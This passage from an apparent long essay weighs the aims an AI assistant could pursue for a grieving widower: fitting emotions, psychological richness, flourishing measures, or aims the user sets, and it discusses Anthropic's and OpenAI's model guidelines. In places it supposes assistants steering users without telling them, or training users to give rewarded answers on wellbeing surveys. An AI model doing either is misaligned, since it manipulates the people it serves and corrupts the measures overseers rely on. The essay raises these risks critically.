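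Much grief seems to bring no self-knowledge. A woman might grieve deeply for the grandmother she visited every Sunday and learn nothing new about herself. Cholbi doesn't claim that grief always brings self-knowledge. He claims only that people who miss out on it have less good lives than they could have had, not that they are in a bad state. This claim still assumes that self-knowledge is good for people, a question Cholbi leaves for another occasion.

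Cholbi's argument also differs from the argument from fit. He values grief for what it can bring, and says a divorce or an estrangement can bring the same thing. The granddaughter's grief would fit her loss whether or not she gained anything by it.

### Fitting and still bad for the person

An emotion can fit its object and still do harm, so fit is one consideration among several. Schönherr discusses a mother who has just lost her husband and has children to look after. Her grief fits her loss, but her children will suffer if it overwhelms her, so she may have most reason overall to grieve less.

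Fitting grief could also last a very long time. Moller and the philosopher Berislav Marušić both conclude that grief never stops being fitting. Schönherr shows that this depends on what grief responds to. If the widower's grief responds to the death of someone he loved when she died, those facts will never change, and his grief will fit as well in thirty years as it does now. If it responds to the death of someone he still loves, it fits only as long as he loves her. On that view people may still grieve too little, because grief often fades faster than love. The philosopher Oded Na'aman suggests instead that grief becomes less fitting the longer it goes on.

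If grief remains fitting forever, an assistant that cared only about fit would have a reason to revive the widower's grief every evening for the rest of his life. Schönherr warns against rejecting the view too quickly, even for this seemingly good reason, because the sense that it is all right to stop grieving may be a judgement about what is reasonable overall, not about fit.

The assistant can't aim only at fitting emotions. A fitting emotion is better understood as one that people can have without making a mistake than as one they are obliged to have. A single newspaper contains enough bad news to merit sorrow all day, but nobody thinks its readers should feel that much sorrow.

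### The psychologically rich life

The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate argue that a psychologically rich life is a third kind of good life, besides a happy one and a meaningful one. In *A psychologically rich life* (2021), they describe it as a life of varied, interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. According to the summary of their theory in *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful*, a happy life offers comfort and security and leads to personal satisfaction, a meaningful life offers purpose and leads to a contribution to society, and a rich life leads to wisdom.

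Researchers measure richness with a 17-item questionnaire. In *Psychological richness as a distinct dimension of well-being*, people rated each statement, such as "My life has been full of unique, unusual experiences", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreeing with "I often feel bored with my life" lowered the score.

Oishi and Westgate report that a "nontrivial number" of people around the world would choose a psychologically rich life over a happy or meaningful one. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness* describes them as a substantial minority across several cultures. But Kashdan writes in *Psychological Richness* that when people have to pick one, happiness comes first, meaning second and richness a distant third. People who described their ideal life in their own words mentioned things such as family, money and peace, and richness mostly came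 up when researchers included it on a checklist. People in nine countries also rated their own lives higher on happiness and meaning than on richness.

A rich life has some connection with painful emotion. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) asked 158 American students and then 435 American adults about 100 emotions they might have felt in the past month, and looked for the few that best predicted each kind of good life. Happiness, satisfaction and a lack of regret marked a happy life in both groups. Grief, along with delight or thrill, marked a rich life.

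Grief contributed little among the students, with a weight of 0.018 in one analysis compared with 0.148 for passion, although it appeared in about nine out of ten repeats on resampled data. The finding also doesn't mean that grief enriches a life, since people with many close relationships have more to lose. Among the adults, hate and embarrassment were associated with less richness. A rich life is therefore quite different from one that scores well on the variety index.

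Todd Kashdan, a psychologist who studies curiosity, says he wanted the idea of richness to succeed, but he raises several problems with it, drawing on a draft reanalysis by other researchers. The most basic is that richness isn't necessarily good for everyone just because some people value it. Kashdan imagines a monk who has spent decades in a stone room feeling mostly contentment. An adventurer's love of novelty doesn't show that the monk has missed anything.

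The definition also ignores whether an experience is pleasant, so starvation or life in a war zone could count as enriching if it changed how someone saw the world. Defenders of richness could reply that richness is only one good among several, and that the harm of a war far outweighs it. That is plausible, but then an assistant couldn't safely pursue richness alone.

It is also unclear whether the questionnaire measures a single thing. The draft reanalysis found that its items fell into four or five groups. *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire in China* (Zhao, Davey and Wan, 2024) found two groups of items in responses from 1,794 high school students, and an Italian study, *The psychologically rich life questionnaire*, found one.

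Even if these problems have answers, richness is mainly a reason to seek new experiences. The widower might join a choir, learn Portuguese and change his mind about religion without feeling any sadder.

### Should a good future keep sorrow?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on how to make powerful AI do what people want, considered a larger version of the question in a 2009 essay, *Serious Stories*. He had once pictured a successful AI as a safe genie that granted people's wishes, and noticed that nobody could set a good story in the resulting world. This suggested the argument that a good life must include some pain, because a world without pain or sorrow contains no stories worth reading, and people wouldn't want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about.

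Yudkowsky doesn't fully accept this, because the best story and the best life meet different standards. Few people feel that their lives are emptier without the mortal danger found in stories. Perhaps stories need effort rather than pain. Or perhaps tragedies grip readers because human brains can feel far more intense pain than pleasure, in which case future technology might correct the imbalance.

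Yudkowsky thinks Pearce is probably right that people could abolish suffering, but he is more attracted to a compromise he calls the path of courage. It would make people stronger and remove the kinds of pain that destroy them, but leave other pain in place, so that there would be "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people." His main reason is a worry that if people deleted large parts of human nature, what remained might collapse into something much simpler, like a machine for maximising pleasure. This worry has little to do with stories. He also suspects that he may just be afraid of the bigger change, and he concludes, "I don't know."

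A reader commenting on *Serious Stories* reverses the question, as De Brigard did with the experience machine, and asks whether a child who grew up in a world without pain should create the kinds of pain that Yudkowsky would keep. If the only reason were to make life more varied or more like a good story, it is hard to see why she should. Someone who believes that emotions should fit their circumstances could answer that she should not create toothache, but that if people in her world still died and their families felt nothing, she would have some reason to give them the capacity for grief. Anyone who finds that cruel has reason to doubt that this kind of fit matters very much.

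### More sadness, or less suppression?

Suppose that a year from now the widower has an excellent month. A grandchild is born and nobody is ill. He feels joy so often that his score for variety falls. An assistant that aimed at variety would have a reason to show him a sad film or remind him of an old quarrel. An assistant that aimed at emotions that fit his circumstances would not, because nothing new has happened that merits sadness. It would also have no reason to arrange a misfortune so that he could respond to it well, because even though a death merits grief, the chance to grieve is no reason to want one.

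If two of his friends died in one month, he might feel little except grief, and his variety score would fall again. His feelings could still fit what had happened. Fit is a reason for his emotions to respond to events, whether that makes them more or less varied.

Aiming at a full range of emotions usually means not suppressing what a person already feels, but it can also mean more negative emotion. Suppose a man jokes about the pains in his chest, or hasn't noticed that his daughter is worn out from driving over every night. Worry would be appropriate, and the assistant should tell him what it has noticed even if that spoils his evening. It needn't try to frighten him, because the facts should be enough to worry him.

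The harder case is someone who knows all the facts and feels nothing, like one of Moller's Super-resilient. Moller's argument gives the assistant some reason to help such a person take in the loss, but the distress this would cause is a reason not to. The idea of fit doesn't determine which reason is stronger.

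## The case for aiming at flourishing rather than feelings

A widower's daughter may care less about how her father feels on a particular evening than about whether he is eating properly, seeing his friends and doing anything he thinks worth doing. People who want an AI to aim at flourishing share her priorities. They treat his feelings as one part of how his life is going, and would accept some months of feeling bad in return for enough of the other parts.

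Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch (2021), in *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being*, explain Aristotle's eudaimonia as a kind of personal excellence, or achieving the best that is within us. Psychologists have tried to measure it with questionnaires but haven't agreed on what to include. According to *The Joyful Life*, researchers have measured eudaimonia in at least 45 ways, using at least 63 constructs.

### Four ways to measure living well

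In 1989, the psychologist Carol Ryff compared theories of maturity, mental health and self-fulfilment and identified six elements they had in common. Her questionnaire measures these by asking people how strongly they agree or disagree with a set of statements.

| Dimension | A high scorer | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Resists social pressure and judges themselves by their own standards | "I tend to be influenced by people with strong opinions" (agreeing lowers the score) |
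| Environmental mastery | Manages daily life competently | "The demands of everyday life often get me down" (agreeing lowers the score) |
| Personal growth | Keeps developing and is open to new experiences | "For me, life has been a continuous process of learning, changing, and growth" |
| Positive relations with others | Has warm, trusting relationships | "I enjoy personal and mutual conversations with family and friends" |
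| Purpose in life | Has goals and a sense of direction | "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life" |
| Self-acceptance | Accepts their good and bad qualities | Being "pleased with how things have turned out" |

Ryff and her co-authors call this "challenged thriving", because people have to work at each dimension. The widower might spend a miserable afternoon sorting out the household accounts his wife used to keep, and manage his life better afterwards. A mood rating that evening would record only the misery. Ryff and her co-authors also point out that the standard questions about happiness had little theory behind them. Social scientists in the mid-twentieth century wanted to track quality of life, so they asked people how satisfied and cheerful they were. A hedonist could reply that hedonism provides the theory those questions lacked.

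Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory starts from three psychological needs: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness (being close to other people). They describe eudaimonic research as defining wellbeing by how far a person is "fully functioning", rather than by pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Martela and Sheldon (2019) propose using the psychological needs to assess eudaimonic wellbeing and to explain how economic and social conditions affect people. The needs also give an AI specific things to look out for. An assistant that filled in all the widower's pension forms might improve his mood but leave him less competent than if it had shown him how.

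Martin Seligman, a leading figure in positive psychology, proposed that wellbeing has five elements (PERMA), of which positive emotion is one. The others are engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The usual questionnaire has three questions on each element. Engagement means being absorbed or interested in an activity, and the questions on relationships cover feeling loved, supported and valued.

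The flourishing index of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, has two questions on each of five domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions, and only one of the ten is about how happy a person usually feels. Others are about whether people understand their purpose in life and whether they can give up some happiness now for more later. A longer version of the index adds financial stability, which VanderWeele considers a means of keeping the other five rather than an end.

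VanderWeele chose the five domains because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake. Seligman likewise says that many people pursue each element of PERMA for its own sake. This is the main reason they give for denying that wellbeing consists only of feelings. It has the same weakness as the argument from the experience machine, because people can value things that aren't good for them.

Researchers who specialise in happiness claim less for it than hedonists do. They study hedonic wellbeing, which they call subjective wellbeing. According to Diener (2018), in *Advances and Open Questions in the Science of Subjective Well-Being*, they accept that subjective wellbeing "cannot and should not be equated with well-being". On this view, it is the part of wellbeing that captures how people evaluate their own lives.

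Aiming at flourishing also differs from aiming at a full range of emotions. A person could score well on all four questionnaires while rarely feeling sad, and Urban-Wojcik and colleagues found no link between the variety of people's positive emotions and their eudaimonic wellbeing once they accounted for average mood.

### Do the questionnaires measure the same thing?

An assistant's developers could ignore these distinctions if the people who felt good were the same people who flourished. Some psychologists think the questionnaires come close to showing this. Their evidence is mostly latent correlations, which estimate how closely the traits behind people's answers are related.

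Every questionnaire contains some noise, because people misread questions or answer in a hurry. This noise makes two sets of scores correlate less strongly than the traits they measure. A latent correlation estimates how strongly the traits themselves correlate, without the noise. If two traits correlate at .90, and 80% of the variation in each questionnaire's scores reflects real differences between people, the scores will correlate at .90 × .80, or .72. Researchers work backwards from the correlation between scores to the correlation between traits, usually by comparing several questions or scales for each trait.

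In a 2016 study of 7,617 adults from 109 countries, David Disabato and colleagues found a latent correlation above .90 between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing in each of seven world regions. *Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) compared PERMA with subjective wellbeing in 517 American adults recruited online and found a latent correlation of .98. Kashdan, one of the researchers, took this to mean "Zero differences" in The Creativity Post's *How Many Ways Can We Measure Well-Being?*.

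The two scores still had a correlation of .95 when the researchers left out both happiness and positive emotion, so their agreement doesn't depend only on both including happy feelings. The scores also related similarly to 24 strengths of character, such as kindness and curiosity, with correlations that differed by an average of only .02. When the researchers sorted people by their pattern of answers, they found a low, a middle and a high group, but no group that scored high on one kind of wellbeing and low on the other.

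The size of the correlation depends a good deal on the statistical method. The .98 comes from a method that assigns each scale to one trait in advance, which can overestimate the correlation if a scale really reflects both. When Goodman and colleagues used a more flexible method that lets every scale reflect both traits, the correlation fell to .85. Unexpectedly, relationships grouped with life satisfaction and good moods, while engagement, meaning and accomplishment formed the other group. Other researchers using flexible methods have reported correlations between .36 and .60 among hedonic, psychological and social wellbeing. *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being* also found that Ryff's scales, especially autonomy, growth and purpose, clustered apart from measures of mood and satisfaction.

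These differences in method lead to very different estimates for individuals. At a latent correlation of .98, a person's position on one trait would typically differ from their position on the other by about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual unit for how much people vary. The typical gap would be more than half a standard deviation at .85 and a full standard deviation at .50. An assistant could safely ignore a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation in most users, but it could hardly ignore a full one.

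Some of the agreement may also come from how the questions are worded. A man who says that the demands of everyday life get him down is describing his mood as well as his mastery of his surroundings. Someone who says they are pleased with how life has turned out has more or less answered the question about life satisfaction.

Even a correlation of .98 between two completely distinct questionnaires wouldn't make the traits they measure identical. Houses with more floor space have more rooms, so one could guess either number from the other, but knocking down an inside wall removes a room without changing the floor space. A builder needs to know what each alteration will do, which the correlation doesn't show, and so does an AI that changes people's lives. The studies compare people at one time, so they can't show whether the easiest ways of improving the widower's mood would also give him more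 purpose.

### What Seligman and Ryff reply

In *PERMA and the building blocks of well-being*, Seligman (2018) accepts the .98 correlation between PERMA and subjective wellbeing. He had doubted that any single number could sum up wellbeing, but the finding persuaded him that subjective wellbeing probably does so as a first approximation. He denies that this makes PERMA redundant, because he had offered it as a list of what wellbeing is made of, not as a new kind of wellbeing.

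Seligman compares measuring wellbeing to rating baseball pitchers. If fans rate pitchers overall and also rate their fast balls, curve balls and knuckle balls, the three separate ratings may predict the overall rating almost perfectly. But a coach who looked only at the overall rating could only tell his players, "Pitch well!" Similarly, a therapist who looked only at subjective wellbeing could only tell clients to be more satisfied. Seligman adds that people who feel good about their lives may rate everything in them generously, which would inflate the correlations between overall and separate ratings. He therefore suggests asking spouses about marriages, and bosses and employees about accomplishments.

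This is a good defence of PERMA as a guide to what to work on, but it weakens the case for making flourishing the target. If the five elements matter because they build subjective wellbeing, an AI should aim at subjective wellbeing and use the elements as means. A hedonist could agree with most of that. To defend flourishing as a separate target, Seligman would need his other claim, that people value the elements for their own sake.

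The reply also doesn't explain why PERMA should have these five elements. Goodman and colleagues cite a review that found 196 facets of wellbeing in 99 questionnaires, enough for 2,289,653,184 different sets of five. Seligman answers that a good list should, among other things, be short and suggest ways to help. He admits that PERMA isn't complete and names health, vitality and responsibility as other candidates.

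Ryff defends a stronger distinction between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing. In a national sample of American adults, she and her colleagues found that the two were related but that a statistical model fitted best when it treated them as separate. Goodman and colleagues list the same analysis among studies with latent correlations between .76 and .97, so the two sides disagree partly about what counts as a high correlation. Ryff's better evidence is that hedonic and eudaimonic scores change differently with people's circumstances.

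### Where the scores come apart

Age gives the clearest example. Ryff and colleagues report that positive affect and life satisfaction tend to rise with age, at least until late in life, while purpose and personal growth decline among American adults between 25 and 75, which suggests that the two sets of scores don't measure exactly the same thing. Ryff and colleagues suggest that retirement and longer lives leave older people with too few useful roles. But a woman of 75 who has raised her children and finished her career may have fewer goals because she has met them. An assistant that treated her lower purpose score as a problem could push her into projects she doesn't want.

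The Global Flourishing Study, which is following about 200,000 people in 22 countries, fits the hedonic half of this pattern. Hilliard and colleagues report that average scores for happiness and life satisfaction across the countries are highest among people who are older, married, retired or more educated, and among those who attend religious services more than once a week. The study's domains can follow quite different patterns, so a composite score might stay level while one domain improved and another got worse.

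In the United States, Black adults report less happiness and life satisfaction than white adults on average, but Ryff and colleagues describe a study in which Black adults scored higher on all six dimensions of eudaimonic wellbeing. The proposed explanation is that people facing disadvantage may build strengths such as purpose, with help from religious communities and pride in their group. If so, a system that measured only eudaimonic wellbeing could miss much of the harm that discrimination does. Someone who favours flourishing therefore has good reason to measure feelings too.

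People within a group also differ. Pike, Rillamas-Sun and colleagues (2021) sorted over 80,000 older women by their answers to questions about wellbeing in *Assessing Well-Being Among Aging Women*. About 47% scored highest on every measure and 11% scored lowest. Another 33% had lower hedonic and higher eudaimonic scores, and 9% had the reverse. Goodman and colleagues found no such mixed groups, perhaps because they studied far fewer people and asked different questions. If the pattern in the larger study holds elsewhere, an assistant that aimed only at mood would misjudge a large minority of its users.

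Whether the two kinds of wellbeing affect health differently is less clear. In *Longitudinal Profiles of Psychological Well-Being and Health*, a study of Japanese adults, people with persistently low scores on either kind reported worse health than those with persistently high scores. Positive affect accounted for about 3% of the differences in how healthy people felt, and each of Ryff's dimensions accounted for between 1% and 4%.

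In 2013, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues reported that people with more eudaimonic wellbeing had less of a pattern of gene activity associated with long-term adversity. In this pattern, immune cells increase inflammation and weaken their defences against viruses. People with more hedonic wellbeing didn't show the same difference. Nick Brown and colleagues objected in 2014 that scores for the two kinds of wellbeing were very highly correlated, and that answers to the questionnaire didn't divide into the two kinds Fredrickson's team had assumed.

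Fredrickson's side then tested two new samples. *Psychological Well-Being and the Human Conserved Transcriptional Response to Adversity* reports the same link with eudaimonic wellbeing on both the original questionnaire and Ryff's, and no sign that the overlap between the scores had distorted the result. Brown's side reanalysed 122 people from the follow-up research and, in *More Questions than Answers*, again found little support for splitting the original questionnaire in two. The new samples and second questionnaire make the finding harder to dismiss, but a disputed pattern of gene activity is still a poor reason to prefer one target for an AI over another, because even if confirmed, it wouldn't show that anyone lived a better life.

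### How the OECD chose

Governments face a similar choice when they decide what to ask citizens about their wellbeing. In its guidelines, the OECD divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia, and says each has value in itself. It treats all three as only part of wellbeing, alongside income, health, safety, social connections and other things.

When the OECD revised its shortest recommended survey, it seemed to favour eudaimonia over feelings. The 2013 version included questions about how happy, worried and depressed people felt the day before. In the 2025 version, the OECD dropped those questions, kept the ones about life satisfaction and how worthwhile people find what they do, and added one about pain over the past week. It tells interviewers not to separate physical from psychological pain, so the widower's grief could count as pain.

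The reasons for the change were mostly practical. The OECD (2025) explains that questions about yesterday need large samples, and that no single question can sum up all of a person's feelings. It still recommends the emotion questions for surveys with enough people and space. It kept the question about worthwhile activities because nearly all the leading theories of eudaimonia include meaning or purpose, and because the answers differ from those on life satisfaction and help to predict health. Seven member countries were already using it regularly. If a survey has room for only one question, the OECD recommends life satisfaction.

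A longer list of eudaimonic questions adds autonomy, competence, self-acceptance and personal growth, but leaves out relationships, which are central for both Ryff and self-determination theory. The OECD agrees that relationships matter a great deal, but isn't sure whether they are part of subjective wellbeing or a cause of it, and plans separate guidelines for them. It also says negative emotions are normal and even healthy, but become a concern when they outweigh positive ones.

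The OECD keeps life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia as separate scores, so a statistical office can publish all three and let ministers debate which matters most. But developers who reward an AI for good conversations have to decide which of two conversations was better, even when one improved the user's mood and the other improved their sense of purpose.

### Flourishing as a target

That decision begins with which domains to include. Hilliard and colleagues built a benchmark for AI systems on VanderWeele's index and added faith and spirituality as a domain, because research by the Barna Group links faith to flourishing. VanderWeele had treated religious community as a route to flourishing, like family or work, rather than a component of it. If the widower were a contented atheist, an assistant following VanderWeele's account might suggest a church if he seemed lonely, but an assistant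 that counted faith as a component would have a reason to suggest one even if he weren't lonely.

Weights are just as hard to choose. Suppose a demanding volunteer job would raise the widower's score for meaning by 3 points but lower his happiness and health by 1 point each. With equal weights, he gains 1 point overall. If happiness and health count double, he loses 1. Research on how the domains correlate can't establish which weighting is right, and equal weighting is also a choice. *Optimising for Flourishing* acknowledges that its own weights aren't empirically calibrated and that its measure isn't ready to be used alone as a reward for AI systems. It calls for giving the public a say in the specification and for safeguards so that gains in one domain can't hide serious losses in another.

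Individual questions contain value judgements too. On Ryff's scale, people score lower on autonomy if they tend to be influenced by others with strong opinions. That scoring may suit someone with a domineering brother, but a woman who gladly defers to her parents on important decisions might see her deference as part of being a good daughter. An assistant trained to raise her score would have a reason to encourage her to defer less, and she might never learn that a questionnaire had shaped its advice.

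These questionnaires also depend on people's own impressions of their lives. The OECD defines eudaimonia broadly as a "feeling that one is living well". In Kagan's example, the businessman whose family secretly despise him would report warm relationships and a worthwhile life, and score about as well as if they loved him. So a flourishing questionnaire doesn't by itself avoid the objection that leads many people to reject hedonism. An assistant could also raise the widower's score by telling him that his days were full of meaning, without helping him do anything with them. Defenders of flourishing can reply that the questionnaire is only a proxy, but then developers need evidence beyond his own answers, such as whether his friends still visit.

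Feedback on flourishing is slow as well. The widower can report a better mood within an hour, but it may take years to find out whether he has grown or built a close friendship. By then he may have moved house, fallen ill or met someone, and nobody could tell what the assistant had contributed. Developers would be tempted to use a faster signal, such as how meaningful he found tonight's conversation, which would have many of the same problems as a nightly mood rating.

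### What evidence would matter for an AI

The most useful evidence would come from changing an AI's aim and seeing whether mood and flourishing respond differently. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of two assistants, one trained to improve the mood they report each evening and the other trained to improve their answers about competence, purpose and relationships over several months. After a year or more, researchers could compare the groups on all of these measures. They would also need reports from family and friends, since each assistant might teach its users to give the answers it was rewarded for.

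If an assistant trained to improve mood did at least as well on everything as one trained to promote flourishing, developers would have little reason to use the slower and more contentious measures of flourishing. If it made users happier but left them with fewer friends or less able to manage their own affairs, the distinction between mood and flourishing would matter, however closely the two had been correlated beforehand. A small trial that found no difference would be weak evidence, because changes in purpose or friendship may be modest at first.

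Seligman also suggests testing whether the elements of PERMA predict people's later subjective wellbeing once their present subjective wellbeing is known. If, among users who are equally happy today, those with closer friendships were happier in five years, even a hedonist would want the assistant to pay attention to friendships. But if a user ended up with more purpose and a permanently lower mood, no data could show whether he was better off. Someone would have to decide how much purpose and mood each count, and the user has an obvious claim to be asked.

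## The case for letting each person set the aim

On the fourth view, an AI should serve the emotional aims the widower holds on reflection, and no developer, psychologist or government should decide how he ought to feel. His wishes would therefore matter even when they aren't needed to break a tie between purpose and mood. He might want football on weekday evenings and an hour of talk about his wife on Sundays. A neighbour who lost her husband the same month might never want to discuss it with a machine, and the assistant would do as each of them asked.

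Some people reach this view through a conative theory, which equates wellbeing with getting what one wants. If the widower wants to feel his grief, they think he is better off feeling it. Others think the choice is his even if they believe that only pleasure is good for him, much as a surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still needs the patient's consent. John Stuart Mill, himself a hedonist, argued in *On Liberty* that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force anything on him. An assistant that changes the subject isn't forcing anyone, so Mill's principle applies only loosely, but steering a man without telling him still makes a decision for him.

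The words "on reflection" matter because people often want incompatible things. Suppose the widower asks the assistant to read out his wife's old messages for the fifth night running, but last week he asked it to stop him after half an hour because he sleeps badly afterwards. The assistant should follow whichever wish he would stand by after thinking it over, and the safest way to find out is to remind him of the earlier request and ask. Guessing becomes riskier the more the imagined, wiser widower differs from the real one. Yudkowsky once proposed an extreme version, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had longer to think. Laukkonen and colleagues don't assume that people's ideas of a good life would ever converge.

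### The feelings people want

The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes how people feel from how they would like to feel. In 2006, Tsai, Brian Knutson and Helene Fung compared European Americans, Asian Americans and Hong Kong Chinese. Both American groups valued high-energy feelings such as excitement more than the Hong Kong group did, while Asian Americans and Hong Kong Chinese valued calm more than European Americans did. Culture affected the feelings people wanted more than the feelings they had.

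One explanation, from research cited in *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being*, is that excitement can disturb group harmony, which matters more in collectivist cultures. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, whose title refers to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, adds that Confucian traditions value a balance of pleasures and pains over a life of maximum pleasure. The aim of good feeling also fits rather poorly with how ordinary people define happiness. In *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*, harmony was the most common psychological definition in every country studied except Croatia.

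These findings count against giving every user the same emotional target. An assistant that took positive feelings to mean energetic pleasure would push many users towards a feeling they value less than calm.

But a hedonist could let people choose between excitement and calm, since both are pleasant. Evidence about unpleasant feelings is more relevant to the widower. *Did you really need to ask?* cites research in which people from individualist cultures were more likely to want as much positive and as little negative feeling as possible, and people from interdependent cultures rated negative emotions as less harmful. *Psychometric properties of the Arabic Fear of Happiness Scale*, a study of Lebanese adults, describes some people's belief that happiness may bring bad consequences.

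In 2014, Birgit Koopmann-Holm and Tsai found that American sympathy cards had less negative and more positive content than German ones, and that European Americans wanted to avoid negative feelings more than Germans did. This stronger wish helped explain why Americans felt less comfortable than Germans dwelling on the negative when they imagined consoling someone whose father had died. An assistant trained mostly on American raters' judgements could therefore learn a style of condolence that a German mourner would find evasive.

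These are differences between averages. Plenty of Americans want calm, and some people in Hong Kong want excitement, so an assistant that guessed a user's wishes from nationality would often be wrong. The research supports asking people more than it supports setting a separate target for each country.

### Whether it helps to feel what one wants to feel

If everyone were happiest feeling the most pleasant emotions, it wouldn't matter much to their wellbeing that people want to feel different ones. In *The secret to happiness* (2017), Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues tested this on 2,324 university students in eight countries, including Brazil, China, Ghana and the United States. They asked the students which emotions they felt and which they wanted to feel, and measured their wellbeing and symptoms of depression.

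The researchers compared two predictions. On the usual view in happiness research, people are happier the more pleasant emotion they feel. On a view they take from Aristotle, people are happier the more they feel the emotions they want to feel. Suppose two women both rate their usual anger at 2 out of 5. One is content with that, while the other, whose brother keeps borrowing money and never repays it, wishes hers were a 4. The first view gives no reason to expect a difference in happiness, but the second predicts that the contented woman is happier and that the other would be happier if she were angrier.

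*The secret to happiness* reports that, across cultures, people who more often felt the emotions they wanted to feel were happier, whether those emotions were pleasant or unpleasant. This was true even of people who wanted to feel pleasant emotions less, or unpleasant emotions more, than they did. About 11% wanted to feel less of emotions such as love and empathy, and about 10% wanted to feel more of emotions such as anger and hatred.

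Those figures suggest that an assistant would often do the same thing under either view. Most students wanted more pleasant and less unpleasant emotion than they had, so an assistant that served their wishes would also try to improve their mood.

Mad in America's *More to Happiness Than Feeling Good, Study Finds* notes that the study covered few categories of emotion. The unpleasant ones were anger, hatred, hostility and contempt, so the study didn't test whether people who want to feel sad are happier when they do. The students in the study may also differ from older people, who have lost more.

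The direction of cause is also unclear. Wanting to feel different is already a kind of dissatisfaction, so it would be surprising if people with a large gap between their actual and desired feelings were as happy as others. Tsai and her colleagues had also found that people with larger gaps were more depressed, which supports the link, but depression could widen the gap rather than result from it.

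Even if closing the gap does make people happier, an assistant can close it by changing either what they feel or what they want to feel. It could help the woman stand up to her brother, or persuade her that a 2 is enough.

### Guidance people have agreed to

*Positive Alignment* contains the most developed proposal for letting users set the aim. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that work on AI safety has mostly tried to stop systems from doing harm, and that a system could obey every rule against harm and still do little for its users. They want developers to also support "user-authored" flourishing, meaning that people decide what flourishing consists of for them.

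The paper doesn't choose among hedonic, conative, objective list and perfectionist theories of wellbeing, on the grounds that the things they value tend to support each other. Virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. This is plausible over a whole life, but it is little help when the goods compete, as they do on an evening when the widower could either talk about his wife or feel cheerful. The paper also allows that a flourishing life may include struggle and sometimes suffering, which is inconsistent with automatically favouring cheerfulness.

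The paper proposes a rule about who decides in such conflicts. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. Some users might want an assistant that just follows instructions, and others might choose one that holds them to their long-term plans. The paper compares the second kind of assistant to a lawyer or doctor, whose clients want better judgement than their own but keep the final decision.

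So the same behaviour can be acceptable or not, depending on who chose the goal behind it. If the widower has asked for help seeing more people, the assistant can remind him of that when he wants to cancel lunch. If he has never said anything like that and the developers have decided that lonely users should go out more, the same reminder imposes their goal on him, however kindly it is worded.

Consent doesn't settle how far the guidance may go, though. A man who asks for help to get back on his feet has probably not agreed to an assistant that discourages calls to his sister-in-law because they make him cry. The limits of consent would be easier to apply if people authorised particular kinds of guidance, could see when the assistant was using them, and could withdraw permission at any time. Even so, Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI may put a user's long-term flourishing ahead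 of what the user wants, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Two companies whose staff helped write that paper also publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's is a constitution for its model Claude. Anthropic uses the constitution in training but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should care about users' wellbeing, including their long-term wellbeing, and respect their right to make decisions within their own purview. It says technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and that Claude should not do this, flatter people, or try to maximise how much they use or rely on Claude. Whether reliance is acceptable depends a good deal on whether the person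 would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while helping them find other sources of it.

The constitution draws on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life, without defining wellbeing or mentioning a scale for measuring it. It treats isolating people and encouraging unhealthy patterns as harmful, moralising and paternalism as disrespectful, and honesty, real connection and support for a person's growth as signs of care. Connection and growth are on most lists of flourishing, so in substance the document is closer to that view. It also leaves a lot to the user. When someone wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy. Users can also tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles,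 provided there are no signs of risk. The widower could therefore ask Claude just to listen.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

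In the passage most relevant to feelings, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that optimises for immediate approval fails people when they most need its abilities, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think, but must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

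Of the two documents, the Model Spec is closer to letting each person set the aim. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone. The October revision also removed the sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz regrets this because he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style.

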